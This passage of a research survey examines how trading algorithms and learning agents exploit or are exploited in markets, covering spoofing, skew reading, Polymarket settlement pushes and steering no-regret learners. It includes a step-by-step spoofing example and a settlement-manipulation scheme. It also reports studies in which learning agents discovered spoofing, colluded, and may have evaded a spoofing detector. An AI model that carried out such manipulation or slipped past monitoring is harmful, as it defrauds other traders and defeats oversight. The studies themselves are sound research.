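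The effect of a trade may also fade, and *Price manipulation in models of the order book* (Gatheral, 2009) summarises the conditions for this case. If the effect decays exponentially, it must again be proportional to the quantity traded to prevent manipulation. If it decays more slowly, following a power law, a response that is not proportional to size can also be safe, provided that the exponents for decay and size satisfy certain inequalities. Whether a market maker can be exploited when its quotes do not respond in proportion to trade size therefore depends on how those quotes recover.

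All these conditions concern how prices respond to orders, and they can miss profits that arise when prices force other people to trade. For example, a fund's rules may require it to sell when a published price falls below some level. A trader who pushes the price below that level can profit from the fund's sales. *Optimal attacks* shows that a market can satisfy Huberman and Stanzl's condition and still allow profitable round trips of this kind.

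### Learning to manipulate from limited data

The two traders in Oslo worked out the program's rule by watching its quotes. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) tests whether a reinforcement-learning agent can find a profitable round trip by trial and error. In the simulated market, a trade's permanent effect on the price grows with the 0.1 power of its size. A trade ten times as large moves the price only 26% further, so size matters almost as little as it did with Timber Hill's program. Each trade also carries a temporary cost that grows with its size.

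The agent had 21 steps to buy and sell, and had to finish with no inventory. It observed only the time, the price and its own holdings, and it trained for 500 episodes. Tsaknaki and colleagues compared it with a more traditional method that used the correct formula for the price response but estimated the formula's three parameters from either 500 or 5,000 simulated orders. As a benchmark, they also calculated a strategy that used full knowledge of the market.

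| Average profit, in ten-thousandths | High volatility | Intermediate volatility | Low volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, 500 episodes | 11 | 5 | 5 |
| Formula fitted to 500 orders | −5,942 | −2,562 | −1,071 |
| Formula fitted to 5,000 orders | −4,082 | 1 | 13 |
| Full knowledge of the market | 48 | 25 | 23 |

At high volatility, chance could explain all the profits in the table. At low and intermediate volatility, the agent's profit was small but statistically distinguishable from zero. The agent outperformed the fitted formula at intermediate volatility, even when the formula had ten times as much data. At low volatility, the formula fitted to 5,000 orders earned more than the agent.

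The traditional method suffered from bad estimates. With 500 orders at intermediate volatility, for example, it estimated the exponent at 0.79 instead of 0.1, then calculated the best strategy from that wrong value. The reinforcement-learning agent did not need these estimates, and it also traded cautiously. Its average profit at intermediate volatility was a fifth of the benchmark's, but its results varied much less.

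The study is good evidence that an agent can learn to manipulate a market without a model of it. However, the agent succeeded only when volatility was five to nine times lower than the study's high level, which is the realistic one. The researchers derived that level from Microsoft's share price and from data on large real orders.

The other weakness is the reward, which at each step was the price multiplied by the number of shares the agent bought, minus a cost for trading quickly. This encouraged the agent to buy, and the requirement to finish with no inventory then forced it to sell everything in the last step. When the researchers reversed the sign of the price term, the agent learned to trade in the opposite direction. In this market, making many small trades one way and then one large trade back is profitable in either direction. The reward and the forced final trade may therefore have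 led the agent to a profitable pattern without it comparing profits.

The market in this study also responded to orders the same way in every episode, even after being exploited, so the results don't show how the agent would do against a market maker that changed its quotes after losing money.

### Reading the skew

A counterparty can also profit from a market maker's skew without changing it. Suppose the Avellaneda–Stoikov market maker quotes 97.15 and 98.85 while the mid-price is 100. Its quotes are centred on 98, 2.00 below the mid-price, and each share it holds lowers them by 0.40. Anyone who knows this rule can work out that it holds five shares and is trying to sell.

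Dealers call people who do this skew sniffers, and *Optimal Quoting under Adverse Selection and Price Reading* (Barzykin, Bergault and colleagues, 2025) calls the practice price reading. A sniffer who expects a dealer to sell can sell first, elsewhere in the market. The price then falls while the dealer still holds its inventory. The round-trip calculation doesn't protect the dealer here, because the sniffer doesn't need to trade with the dealer.

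Skew is an imperfect signal of inventory, however. *On a Simple Relationship Between Order Imbalance, Skew and Width* (Cotton, 2026) shows that a dealer who expects more sellers than buyers should lower its quotes even when it holds nothing. In Cotton's model, if 60% of customers are sellers, the dealer should lower its midpoint by about a fifth of the market width, the average distance between the fair price and the best competing quote. A dealer with low quotes may have too much inventory or may only expect to acquire some, and in either case a sniffer learns something about what the dealer knows.

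#### Two opposing corrections

Barzykin and colleagues worked out how a dealer should change its quotes in response. In their model, the dealer shows different prices to different groups of clients, and the market price drifts in the direction of the skew that the sniffers see. The dealer therefore makes two corrections to its quotes, in opposite directions.

Sniffers make inventory more expensive to hold, because the price tends to move against it. The dealer should therefore skew its quotes more strongly for all clients, to get rid of inventory sooner, and widen its spread even when it has no inventory, to cover the extra risk. But a stronger skew reveals more about its inventory to the sniffers, so the dealer should skew its quotes less for client groups that contain them than for other groups.

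How much the dealer should hold back depends on how much the sniffers trade. If a group reads the quotes but also trades often, it helps the dealer reduce its inventory, so the dealer should hold back only a little. The dealer should hold back much more from a group that watches closely and rarely trades.

The researchers simulated a dealer in a busy currency market with two groups of clients, one of which contained sniffers. They compared three ways of responding:

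- Ignoring the sniffers lowered the dealer's average profit and left its risk unchanged.
- Showing the sniffers no skew restored the profit but increased the risk considerably, especially when the sniffers did much of the trading.
- Using both corrections gave a higher profit and a lower risk than ignoring the sniffers.

The corrected quotes worked best when sniffers were a small part of the business. When nearly all the trading came from the group with sniffers, showing that group no skew could be competitive on risk-adjusted profit. The formulas are approximations that hold best when price reading has a small effect, and the researchers chose the strength of the sniffers' reaction instead of estimating it from real trades. The ranking of the three methods could change if sniffers reacted much more strongly.

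Barzykin and colleagues also point out that a dealer using the corrected quotes can earn more than it would if there were no sniffers. They attribute this to a controlled drift in the price. In the model, sniffers push the price in whichever direction the quotes lean, so a dealer with too much inventory could profit from this predictable response by showing them quotes that lean upwards. The model assumes that sniffers keep reacting the same way, but real sniffers who lost money on misleading quotes would probably learn to ignore them.

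## False signals and moved reference prices

Some counterparties manipulate the evidence that other traders use to judge what an asset is worth. They create or distort a signal, such as a waiting order or a published price, and profit when those traders act on it.

An informed trader's order also changes what others believe, but it moves their estimates towards the true value. A trader who sells to the Avellaneda–Stoikov market maker to push its quotes down changes only its inventory. The mid-price, which is the market maker's only information about the asset's value, doesn't change.

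Traders can also manipulate evidence much more cheaply by displaying orders, which costs almost nothing as long as nobody trades against them. In the Timber Hill case, by contrast, the two traders had to buy real shares to raise the program's quotes, and they paid the spread each time.

### How spoofing works

An exchange's order book lists the limit orders that are waiting to trade, and many traders use it to predict where the price will go next. If far more shares are waiting on the buying side than on the selling side, the price is more likely to rise. Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, give the usual measure, the order-book imbalance:

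imbalance = (volume at best bid − volume at best ask) / (volume at best bid + volume at best ask)

With 500 shares on each side, the imbalance is 0. Another 1,500 shares on the buying side raise it to 0.6.

A spoofer places large orders to make supply or demand look greater than it is, then cancels them before they trade. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) describes the steps. In this version, which uses invented prices, the bid starts at 100.00 and the ask at 100.10.

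1. The spoofer buys 1,000 shares at 100.10.
2. It places orders to buy 5,000 more at 99.95, just below the best bid.
3. Other traders take these orders for real demand and raise their prices, so the bid is now 100.20 and the ask 100.30.
4. The spoofer moves its false orders up to 100.15, which keeps them near the best bid but behind it in the queue.
5. It sells its 1,000 shares at 100.20 and cancels the false orders.

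The spoofer makes a profit of 100. Its main risk is that a large seller arrives during the fourth step and fills the false orders. The spoofer would then own another 5,000 shares at 100.15, and if the bid fell back to 100.00, selling them would lose 750. Fabre and Challet explain that spoofers therefore rarely place false orders at the best price. Spoofers usually put them deeper in the book, where the simple imbalance formula does not count them but traders who look at several price levels still see them.

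### Honest orders that look the same

Honest traders also cancel orders. Someone who offers to buy 5,000 shares and withdraws the offer after hearing bad news changes the order book as much as a spoofer does, and a trader who bought because of that offer may lose money. But until it was withdrawn, the offer accurately showed that someone wanted the shares at that price.

Under US law, an order counts as spoofing if the trader already intends to cancel it when placing it. Intent is hard to establish for a program that has learned to trade on its own. Byrd notes that the regulator's guidance excludes reckless conduct, so spoofing that a program learned without anyone intending it might not be illegal.

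One test that does not rely on intent is whether the trader would still place the order if nobody else could see it. An honest buyer would, because a hidden order can still trade, but a spoofer would have no reason to, because a false order makes money only through other people's reactions. Researchers could run this test on a learning agent in a simulation by hiding its orders from everyone else and training it again.

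In a real market, the best clue to spoofing is usually the sequence of actions. Byrd gives two sequences made of the same eight actions: an immediate purchase, an immediate sale, three buy orders below the market price and three cancellations. A spoofer buys, places the three orders, sells and then cancels the orders, so it sells at a price that they may have raised. In the innocent sequence, the trader sells when it has no orders waiting and buys while two are waiting, so any rise those orders cause makes its purchase more expensive.

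Public data do not show which orders came from the same trader, so outsiders can only estimate what an order could have achieved. Fabre and Challet trained a neural network on Bitcoin and Ether orders from the exchange Coinbase to predict how the price would move after each new order. They then calculated what a spoofer could expect to gain from that move, and found that 31% of large orders could have been used to spoof the market, though many of them were presumably genuine.

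### Why traders keep reading the order book

Spoofing directly harms only traders who use the order book as evidence, so one might expect them to stop. Wang and Wellman, in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, built a simulated market to study the problem, and Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021) extended it in a longer paper with the same main title. Each trader in the market receives an imprecise estimate of the asset's value and has private reasons for wanting to hold more or less of it. Traders choose between two kinds of strategy:

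- "Zero intelligence" traders ignore the order book and set their prices from their own estimate, with a random margin.
- "Heuristic belief learning" traders use recent orders, including cancelled ones, to estimate how likely an order at each price is to trade.

Wang and colleagues simulated many mixtures of these strategies and looked for approximate equilibria. Without a spoofer, traders in a range of market conditions chose to read the order book. This brought prices closer to the asset's value and increased the traders' total gains. But it also let a simple spoofer push the price in either direction.

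When the traders could adjust to the spoofer, fewer of them read the order book, but some still did. The market remained vulnerable to spoofing, and total gains were lower than without a spoofer. Ignoring the book would have fully protected each trader, but at the loss of useful information from honest orders. Market makers face the same choice in deciding how much to react to trades. The researchers also tested ways to make spoofing harder, such as hiding the best few prices from everyone.

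Their spoofer followed a simple fixed strategy, so the experiment probably understates the harm. Gu et al. (2024) used reinforcement learning to find better spoofing strategies in a similar market. The learned strategies were highly profitable and did more damage than the fixed one.

The belief-learning traders apply a fixed formula to a limited memory of recent orders. They do not learn in the sense of changing their policy, so a false order stops affecting them once it drops out of that memory. The order could have a lasting effect, however, on a program that someone later retrained on the same records.

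### Programs that learn to spoof

A trading program may learn to spoof by itself if spoofing is profitable. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015), an early study, reduced the problem to a small grid. A trader moves across the grid by buying and selling until it reaches a target, and a blocked square represents a contract that nobody will trade. Spoofing moves the blocked square, so from one starting square a spoofer reaches the target in two moves, while an honest trader needs four.

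When spoofing cost the same as honest trading, it was among the best actions in most squares of the grid. A large enough fine removed it from the best actions in every square, but making it less reliable did not, even when it worked only one time in ten. The researchers gave the trader spoofing as a ready-made action, assumed that it could work, and chose a grid on which manipulation could be optimal. The study therefore shows when spoofing is optimal, not how a program would discover it.

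Byrd's simulation comes closer to real discovery. The market contained three groups of traders:

- 500 zero-intelligence traders, which bid and offered at random around their own valuations
- 500 value traders, which bought or sold when the market price differed from their valuations
- 10 order-book-imbalance traders, which traded quickly on short-term predictions from the order book

Byrd first added a hand-written spoofer to check that spoofing worked, then replaced it with a Q-learning agent rewarded only for profit. The agent could buy immediately, place a buy order slightly below the market, sell, cancel or do nothing. None of these actions is improper by itself, but after ten simulated days of training, the agent had learned to combine them into spoofing. Another agent, which could not place or cancel waiting orders, learned to make a small honest profit.

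| Average daily profit per trader, in dollars | Tested agent | Fastest imbalance trader | Other imbalance traders | Value traders | Zero-intelligence traders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed honest policy | 517 | 1,985 | −1,654 | −30 | 55 |
| Restricted learning agent | 405 | 2,123 | −1,776 | −32 | 59 |
| Unrestricted learning agent | 61,764 | −214,718 | −756,587 | 3,413 | 10,510 |
| Learning agent guided by a spoofing detector | 21,871 | −12,070 | −83,964 | 227 | 1,263 |

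The unrestricted agent in the table placed orders for 2,500 shares at a time. With orders for 1,500 shares, it made about $121,000 a day. Byrd set these sizes, so the agent did not have to discover how large a false order should be.

The agent's profit greatly understates the damage. With orders for 2,500 shares, the ten imbalance traders together lost about $7.0 million a day, and the agent received less than 1% of it. Three quarters went to the zero-intelligence traders, who had not caused the false signals but happened to be on the other side of the resulting trades. One player's gain can measure the other's loss in a two-player game, but it is an unreliable measure in a market with many traders. The imbalance traders' losses are unrealistically large, because these traders kept following the same rule however much they lost.

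#### Training an agent not to spoof

To discourage spoofing, Byrd trained a neural network to recognise it from a trader's last 20 actions. On test data, the detector missed one of about 17,000 spoofing sequences. Byrd then used the detector's score to make suspicious actions less likely during training. The agent trained this way had an average spoofing score of 0.04, compared with 0.76 for the unrestricted agent, and still earned about 40 times as much as the honest policy.

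Byrd concludes that the guided agent made this profit without learning to spoof, but the losses in the table give some reason for doubt. Most of the imbalance traders still lost about 50 times as much as they did alongside the honest policy. The detector had learned from variants of a single hand-written spoofer, so the agent may have found a way to mislead the traders that the detector did not recognise. Byrd acknowledges that the method can only inhibit behaviour that the detector recognises, and cites earlier work in which a spoofing program learned to disguise itself as a market maker. Hiding the guided agent's orders from the other traders would show how much of its profit depended on their reactions.

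In *Spoofing and Manipulating*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024) analyse the market maker's decision problem instead of a particular learning algorithm, which gives a more general result. In their model, manipulation arises when a market maker places individually harmless orders in a certain sequence. For example, it may place orders on both sides of the book while wanting to trade on only one. Under the right conditions, any algorithm that finds the most profitable policy will therefore manipulate the book. They find that conditions on Nasdaq favour this, which makes accidental spoofing plausible there but does not show that any program has done it.

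### Speculators and momentum traders

Positive-feedback traders, also called momentum traders, buy after a price has risen and sell after it has fallen. They treat the price as evidence, so anyone who can push the price can mislead them. De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann showed long ago that rational speculators may amplify the effect of such traders. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) derives a version of this result for learning agents.

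Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji had already found that AI traders could learn to collude. They then tested whether AI traders could also learn this kind of manipulation. Goldstein (2026) describes the result in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*. When the asset's value rose, the AI speculators bought heavily at the same time and pushed the price above the new value. They sold while momentum traders were still buying as the price rose, and the price then returned to the asset's value. The speculators profited at the momentum traders' expense.

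Inflating a bubble together is harder than ordinary collusion, as Dou (2026) explains in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*. Once the price is far above the asset's value, each speculator has an incentive to abandon the plan. If one drops out early, no large bubble forms, and the others have little opportunity to punish it. The programs acting as speculators nevertheless learned to coordinate without communicating when momentum trading was strong, using rules that respond when the price crosses certain thresholds.

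These speculators could plan by anticipating how their current trades would affect later conditions. Goldstein reports that simpler Q-learning programs, which only react to past results, behaved differently.

Goldstein also argues that such experiments are a good guide to real markets, because the programs cannot distinguish a simulation from a real market. That removes one common worry about laboratory studies, but what a program learns also depends on the other traders. The momentum traders in the model keep following the price, while real investors who lost money this way might stop, and the strategy would then earn less.

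### Moving a settlement price

A trader can also profit by moving a price that determines what a contract pays. On Polymarket, a prediction market, people can bet on whether Bitcoin's price will be higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. Each contract pays $1 if the bet is right and nothing otherwise.

Suppose a trader has paid $10,000 for 20,000 contracts that pay out if Bitcoin rises, and Bitcoin is slightly below its starting price with ten seconds left. The trader buys enough Bitcoin to push the price above the starting level, then sells it after the window closes. If the price falls back before the sale, the trader may lose $2,000 on the Bitcoin, but the contracts make a $10,000 profit. This works even if everyone knows the price is temporarily wrong, because the contracts pay according to the recorded price.

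In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) looked for signs of this after Polymarket launched the five-minute contract on 12 February 2026. The contract settled on an average of Bitcoin's price across major exchanges, and they measured trading on the largest, Binance. After the launch, net order flow (the difference between buying and selling) in the final ten seconds rose by about 50%. The increase was 3.9 times as large when the bet was close to even, which is when a small push is most likely to decide the outcome. About a quarter of the price movement in these close cases reversed within the next ten seconds, whereas a movement caused by real news would have lasted.

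The researchers then classified a window as manipulated if its final net order flow was among the most extreme 10%, relative to the usual flow in that window. This gave about 1,600 windows. They compared the results when the late trades went against the side that was ahead.

| | Manipulated windows | Normal windows |
|---|---|---|
| Underdog wins a nearly even bet | 65% | 41% |
| Side with a 90–100% chance loses | 34% | 1% |

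Dai and colleagues identified 821 likely manipulators among the roughly 243,000 wallets (trading accounts) that had used the contract. Over two months, these wallets made $8.2 million in the manipulated windows and broke even in the rest. Retail traders lost $7.6 million in the manipulated windows. Market makers lost $0.6 million in those windows but earned $3.1 million in normal ones.

The evidence for the $8.2 million figure is weaker than the evidence that manipulation took place. The researchers chose the 821 wallets by their profits in the manipulated windows, so some may have been lucky, and lucky wallets would also tend to show no unusual profit outside those windows. The table has a similar weakness, because large late trades change more outcomes whatever the reason for them. The price reversals and the concentration of trading in close bets are harder to explain without manipulation.

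Dai and colleagues argue against an innocent explanation for the late trades, which is that market makers were hedging. A market maker that has sold contracts on a rise could buy Bitcoin to offset its risk. But when one side is almost certain to win, the contract's value barely changes with Bitcoin's price, so there is little to hedge. Late trades often overturned bets that were this close to certain. A hedger would also tend to buy gradually as its risk built up, instead of waiting for the last few seconds.

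#### The cost of discounting late trades

In Dai and colleagues' model, Bitcoin market makers know that a late purchase may come from a manipulator, so they raise their prices less in response. If manipulators pushed the price in every window, market makers would largely ignore late purchases, so manipulators profit most by pushing it only some of the time.

The discounting also harms ordinary people who bet on a rise. After someone buys such a contract, Bitcoin market makers become more suspicious of late purchases, including those by traders with real news. The closing price is then less likely to rise when it should. Unlike a manipulator, an ordinary buyer can't compensate by pushing the price up, and so loses money on the contract on average.

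#### Longer windows and averaged prices

Dai and colleagues propose either a longer window, so that a final push is less likely to decide the result, or settlement on an average price. Polymarket's fifteen-minute Bitcoin contract supports a longer window. Net order flow rose by only about 7% in the final ten seconds before settlement, and the researchers found no price reversal.

On 14 August 2026, Polymarket adopted the other remedy and began settling the five-minute contract on the average price over the final 60 seconds. A ten-second push then moves the settlement price by only a sixth as much. The signs of manipulation largely disappeared, and the late pushes that remained no longer changed who won. When applied to the 79 days before the change, the same profit rule identified 921 wallets, which had made $7.4 million in manipulated windows. They made $8,000 in the 79 days after it. Some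 of that fall could again be because the wallets had been lucky before the change, but luck would not explain why the unusual trading also disappeared. The researchers found no sign that manipulators had adapted by spreading their trades over the full minute.

Chan and Shelton recommended calculating a learning market maker's reward by valuing its inventory at an outside price. Anyone who can move that price could also mislead the agent's learning, by making a bad policy look profitable or a good one look unprofitable.

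### The XRP contract of 17 January 2026

Fifteen minutes may be too short for an asset whose price is easier to move than Bitcoin's. On Saturday 17 January 2026, the Polymarket trader a4385 bet on the price of XRP, a smaller cryptocurrency, between 12:45 and 1:00 pm New York time. CoinMarketCap's *Polymarket Trader Nets $233K Exploiting Weekend Liquidity* reports that aggressive buying pushed the price of a bet on a rise to 70 cents, even though XRP had fallen by 0.3%. The crypto exchange MEXC reports that the trader also made a precisely timed trade on Binance during the weekend, when crypto markets are usually thin. MEXC puts the profit at about $200,000 and CoinMarketCap at $233,000. Commentators disagreed over whether this was manipulation.

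The losers included several automated market makers run by individual developers. They probably lost because they judged the bet by XRP's current price. When XRP is down, selling a bet on a rise for 70 cents looks very profitable, but the seller loses money if the buyer then pushes XRP high enough to win the bet.

Neither account describes the bots as learning from their trades, and a fixed pricing rule would be enough to explain the losses. Even a bot that learned would not have found out whether its sales were mistakes until the contract settled, after it had made them all.

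## How a learning rule itself can be exploited

The schemes in Oslo and on Polymarket exploited fixed pricing rules, but a counterparty can also profit from the way an agent changes with experience. Researchers usually study this as a repeated game between a learner, who follows a learning rule, and an optimizer, who knows something about that rule and plans against it.

As with informed traders, exploitability depends on the benchmark, which is different for an agent that never changes and for one that does.

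### Exploiting a fixed policy

The value of a zero-sum game is the most that a player can guarantee per round, on average, against any opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, the value is 0. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024) uses this value as its benchmark for zero-sum games.

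The exploitability of a fixed policy is how much a best response to it earns per round beyond the value of the game. If a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 per round. The game's value is 0, so the policy's exploitability is 0.25, while an equal mix has an exploitability of 0. Attacks on trained Go programs have shown that a policy can win nearly all its games and still be highly exploitable, because ordinary opponents may never find the best response.

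### Predicting a learner's next move

Suppose the player learns by fictitious play, one of the oldest learning rules. In each round it chooses the move that would have earned the most against all the opponent's past moves, and it breaks ties in a fixed order. An optimizer who knows the rule can predict the next move and beat it.

| Round | Learner's totals for rock, paper, scissors | Learner plays | Optimizer plays |
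|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | Rock | Paper |
| 2 | −1, 0, 1 | Scissors | Rock |
| 3 | −1, 1, 0 | Paper | Scissors |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0 | Rock | Paper |

After three rounds the totals are back at zero and the cycle repeats. The optimizer wins every round.

The learner plays each move exactly a third of the time, so its move frequencies match those of an equilibrium player, whose exploitability is 0. It still loses because the optimizer can compute each of its moves from past play.

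### The no-regret guarantee

The usual standard for a learning rule is regret:

regret = (total payoff of the best single action in hindsight) − (learner's total payoff)

A rule is no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows, whatever the opponent does. Fictitious play fails this test. After 3,000 rounds of the cycle above, the learner has lost 3,000, whereas repeating any single move would have earned 0.

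Multiplicative weights, a common no-regret rule, keeps the same totals but plays each action with a probability proportional to e^(η × total), where the learning rate η determines how quickly the learner reacts. With η = 0.1, the learner responds to the optimizer's first paper by playing scissors with probability 0.37 instead of 1, and the optimizer's cycle earns only 0.034 per round. With η = 0.01, a reasonable choice for a game of 10,000 rounds, the cycle earns about 33 in total, compared with 10,000 against fictitious play.

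In any zero-sum game, the optimizer can win only what the learner loses, so the learner's no-regret guarantee also limits the optimizer's earnings. Over T rounds, the optimizer can earn at most T times the value of the game plus the learner's regret. This limit does not hold in other games, where many no-regret rules share a weakness that an optimizer can exploit.

In *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) call a learning rule mean-based if it rarely chooses an action whose total payoff so far is well below another's. Formally, in a game of T rounds, if one action's total is more than γT below another's, the rule chooses the lower-paying action with probability at most γ, where γ shrinks to zero as T grows. Multiplicative weights is mean-based, and so are common versions of several other standard rules. The Q-learning dealers described earlier do not quite fit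 the definition, because they give each new result a fixed weight and gradually forget old ones.

### The Stackelberg value

Outside zero-sum games, an optimizer can often do well just by sticking to one strategy, like the player who kept choosing Up in the earlier example. The Stackelberg value is the most a player can earn per round by committing to a fixed strategy, possibly a random mix, when the other player best-responds to it.

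Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) proved in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that, under mild assumptions, an optimizer can get arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner. The optimizer repeats a strategy close to the best commitment, and the learner settles on its best response to that strategy. Because the optimizer never varies its play, it earns this much without manipulating the learning process. The exploitability of a learning rule is therefore how much more than the Stackelberg value an optimizer can gain per round in a long game. In zero-sum games, the Stackelberg value equals the ordinary value of the game.

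### A game in which steering pays

Deng and colleagues found a small game in which the optimizer can earn more than the Stackelberg value against any mean-based learner. The optimizer chooses a row and the learner chooses a column. The first number in each cell is the optimizer's payoff and the second is the learner's.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
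| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

(In the original, a small positive number that shrinks as the game gets longer takes the place of 0.01.)

The optimizer wants to reach the bottom right cell but can't do so by committing to a fixed strategy. If it plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, and the optimizer loses 2 per round. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, no column gives it more than 0 on average, so the Stackelberg value is 0.

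Now let the optimizer play Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500, against a learner that always picks the column with the highest total so far. (Where totals are equal, the learner chooses the column that suits the optimizer.)

| Rounds | Optimizer plays | Learner plays | Optimizer earns | Learner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 0 | 5 |
| 501–505 | Bottom | Left | 0 | −5 |
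| 506–1,000 | Bottom | Right | 990 | 0 |

During the first half, Left builds up a total of 5 while Mid falls to −500. Once the optimizer switches to Bottom, Left loses its lead within five rounds. Mid is now the best column, but it gains only 1 per round and needs 500 rounds to make up its deficit. In between, Right has the highest total, and the optimizer collects 2 per round.

The optimizer averages about 1 per round over the whole game. Multiplicative weights randomises, so it sometimes plays the other columns, and the optimizer's average against it approaches 1 only in very long games.

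#### What the learner loses

The learner ends with a total of 0, the same as it would have earned if the optimizer had mixed Top and Bottom equally and the learner had answered with Right. The optimizer has gained 990.

This result also meets the no-regret standard, because the best single columns in hindsight, Mid and Right, would have earned 0 too. The learner arguably missed an opportunity, since Mid would have earned it 495 more in the rounds when it played Right, and a stronger guarantee, no-swap-regret, counts such missed gains. But if the learner had switched promptly to Mid, the optimizer would have lost 2 per round, and an optimizer who expected that would not have played Bottom. So it is hard to say that the optimizer took the 495 from the learner.

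So an exploiter's gain can be a poor measure of the harm to its victim with two players as well as in a crowded market like Byrd's.

#### Where this cannot happen

Deng and colleagues also proved that no optimizer can beat the Stackelberg value by a lasting amount per round if the learner has only two actions, or if the two players' payoffs always add up to the same number, as in zero-sum games. A market maker and a single customer nearly meet this second condition, because one gains what the other loses. If each trade counted as a separate round, a no-regret market maker would be fairly safe from being steered by one trader. Dealers who compete for clients do not meet the second condition, because they can all earn more by charging high prices.

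### An auction that takes the whole surplus

In an auction, a seller can exploit a buyer who follows a mean-based rule and take everything the buyer would have gained. Braverman and colleagues illustrate this with a seller who offers the same buyer one item per round. The item is worth 0.25 to the buyer in half the rounds, 0.50 in a quarter and 1.00 in a quarter, and the seller never knows its value in a given round. Over 1,200 rounds, the seller can earn at most 300 with a fixed price, and prices of 0.25, 0.50 and 1.00 all earn that amount.

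Suppose the seller instead allows only two bids, 0 and 1. A bid of 0 costs nothing and wins nothing. A bid of 1 wins the item, which is free for the first 600 rounds and costs 1 for the remaining 600.

The buyer keeps separate totals for each of the three values. When the item is worth 0.50, each free purchase gains the buyer 0.50 and each later purchase, at a price of 1, loses 0.50. The total for bidding 1 stays positive until the very end, so the buyer keeps paying twice what the item is worth. When the item is worth 0.25, each free purchase gains 0.25 and each later one loses 0.75, so the buyer stops after 200 rounds at the high price.

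| Value of the item | Rounds | Free purchases | Purchases at a price of 1 | Buyer's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 600 | 300 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 300 | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 300 | 150 | 150 | 150 |

The seller earns 400 instead of 300. Whether the buyer is worse off depends on the fixed price chosen for comparison. The buyer gains 150 here, and would have gained 300 at 0.25, 150 at 0.50 and nothing at 1.00.

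The full version of the auction offers more bids, each of which starts as a bargain and later becomes expensive. The seller times these changes so that the buyer purchases the item in every round but gains almost nothing overall. The seller's revenue approaches 600, the items' total value to the buyer. The seller doesn't need to know how often each value occurs or which mean-based rule the buyer uses.

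The no-regret guarantee holds here too, because a buyer that never bid would also have ended with nothing. The guarantee protects the buyer from a large average loss, since the buyer can always bid 0, but not from losing its share of the gains from trade.

*Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to any number of mean-based buyers. The seller has to give each item to the buyer who values it most and still leave the buyers with no net gain. The auction alternates between a second-price auction, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, and the same auction with large surcharges. Cai and colleagues call this auction fairly impractical, mainly because it lures buyers into bidding far more than the item is worth to them.

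#### Buyers who never overbid

A buyer can avoid that trap by never bidding above the item's value, but a mean-based buyer that does this can still overpay when the minimum price falls. In another of Braverman and colleagues' examples, a bid of 0.50 always wins the item and pays 0.50, while a bid of 0.25 wins only after the first third of the game. When the item is worth 1.00, the buyer keeps bidding 0.50 to the end, even after 0.25 would be enough. This is because the higher bid makes a profit in the first 400 rounds, and the lower bid's total profit catches up only in the last round. The seller earns 350 over the 1,200 rounds. Real sellers often start high and then cut their prices, so this example seems more relevant to practice than the one with free items.

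Braverman and colleagues defend the buyer's seemingly irrational behavior of buying at a loss for hundreds of rounds. The buyer does not know the seller's plan and can't tell whether high prices are the new norm or an anomaly. If it reacted to every bad stretch, it would make other mistakes.

It is unclear how often real bidders are this vulnerable. Braverman and colleagues cite a study of Bing's advertising auctions in which most bidders' behaviour was consistent with no-regret learning, but this does not show that the bidders were mean-based. Some no-regret rules do not have this weakness, and *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions*, a 2026 paper, aims to design more of them.

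### A buyer who feigns a low value

A buyer can also exploit a seller that learns. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) studies a seller that names a price in each round, which the same buyer accepts or refuses. This arrangement occurs on advertising exchanges, where many auctions have only one bidder.

Suppose each advertising slot is worth 0.80 to the buyer. If the buyer accepts every price up to 0.80, a no-regret seller learns to charge about that much. But if the buyer refuses everything above 0.10, the seller learns to charge about 0.10, and the buyer gains roughly 0.70 per round. A better learning rule makes the price fall sooner. The no-regret guarantee still holds, because 0.10 is the best single price against this buyer, but Amin and colleagues remark that the guarantee "seems fairly useless".

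This tactic reverses the one in the free-item auction, where the optimizer gave up early revenue to make the learner bid too eagerly. Here the optimizer gives up early purchases so that the learner will ask for too little.

By the Stackelberg benchmark, this case is not exploitation, even though the seller loses seven eighths of its revenue. The buyer follows one fixed strategy, refusing any price above 0.10, and the seller best-responds to it, so the buyer earns no more than the Stackelberg value. By learning, the seller gave up the ability to commit to a price. If it had charged 0.79 in every round regardless of refusals, the buyer could have done no better than to accept.

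Amin and colleagues therefore use a different benchmark, strategic regret. It compares the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from a truthful buyer, one who accepts any price below the item's value.

#### Patience

Refusing good offers costs the buyer money at first, so the tactic works only for a buyer who cares enough about later rounds. Amin and colleagues weight each round by how much the buyer cares about it and call the sum of the weights the buyer's horizon. They prove that for any pricing algorithm, some buyer causes a strategic regret of at least one twelfth of the horizon. If the buyer cares equally about every round, the horizon is as long as the game, and the seller's loss per round never disappears. The seller can still learn what the item is worth to the buyer, for example by naming random prices, but cannot profit from the knowledge.

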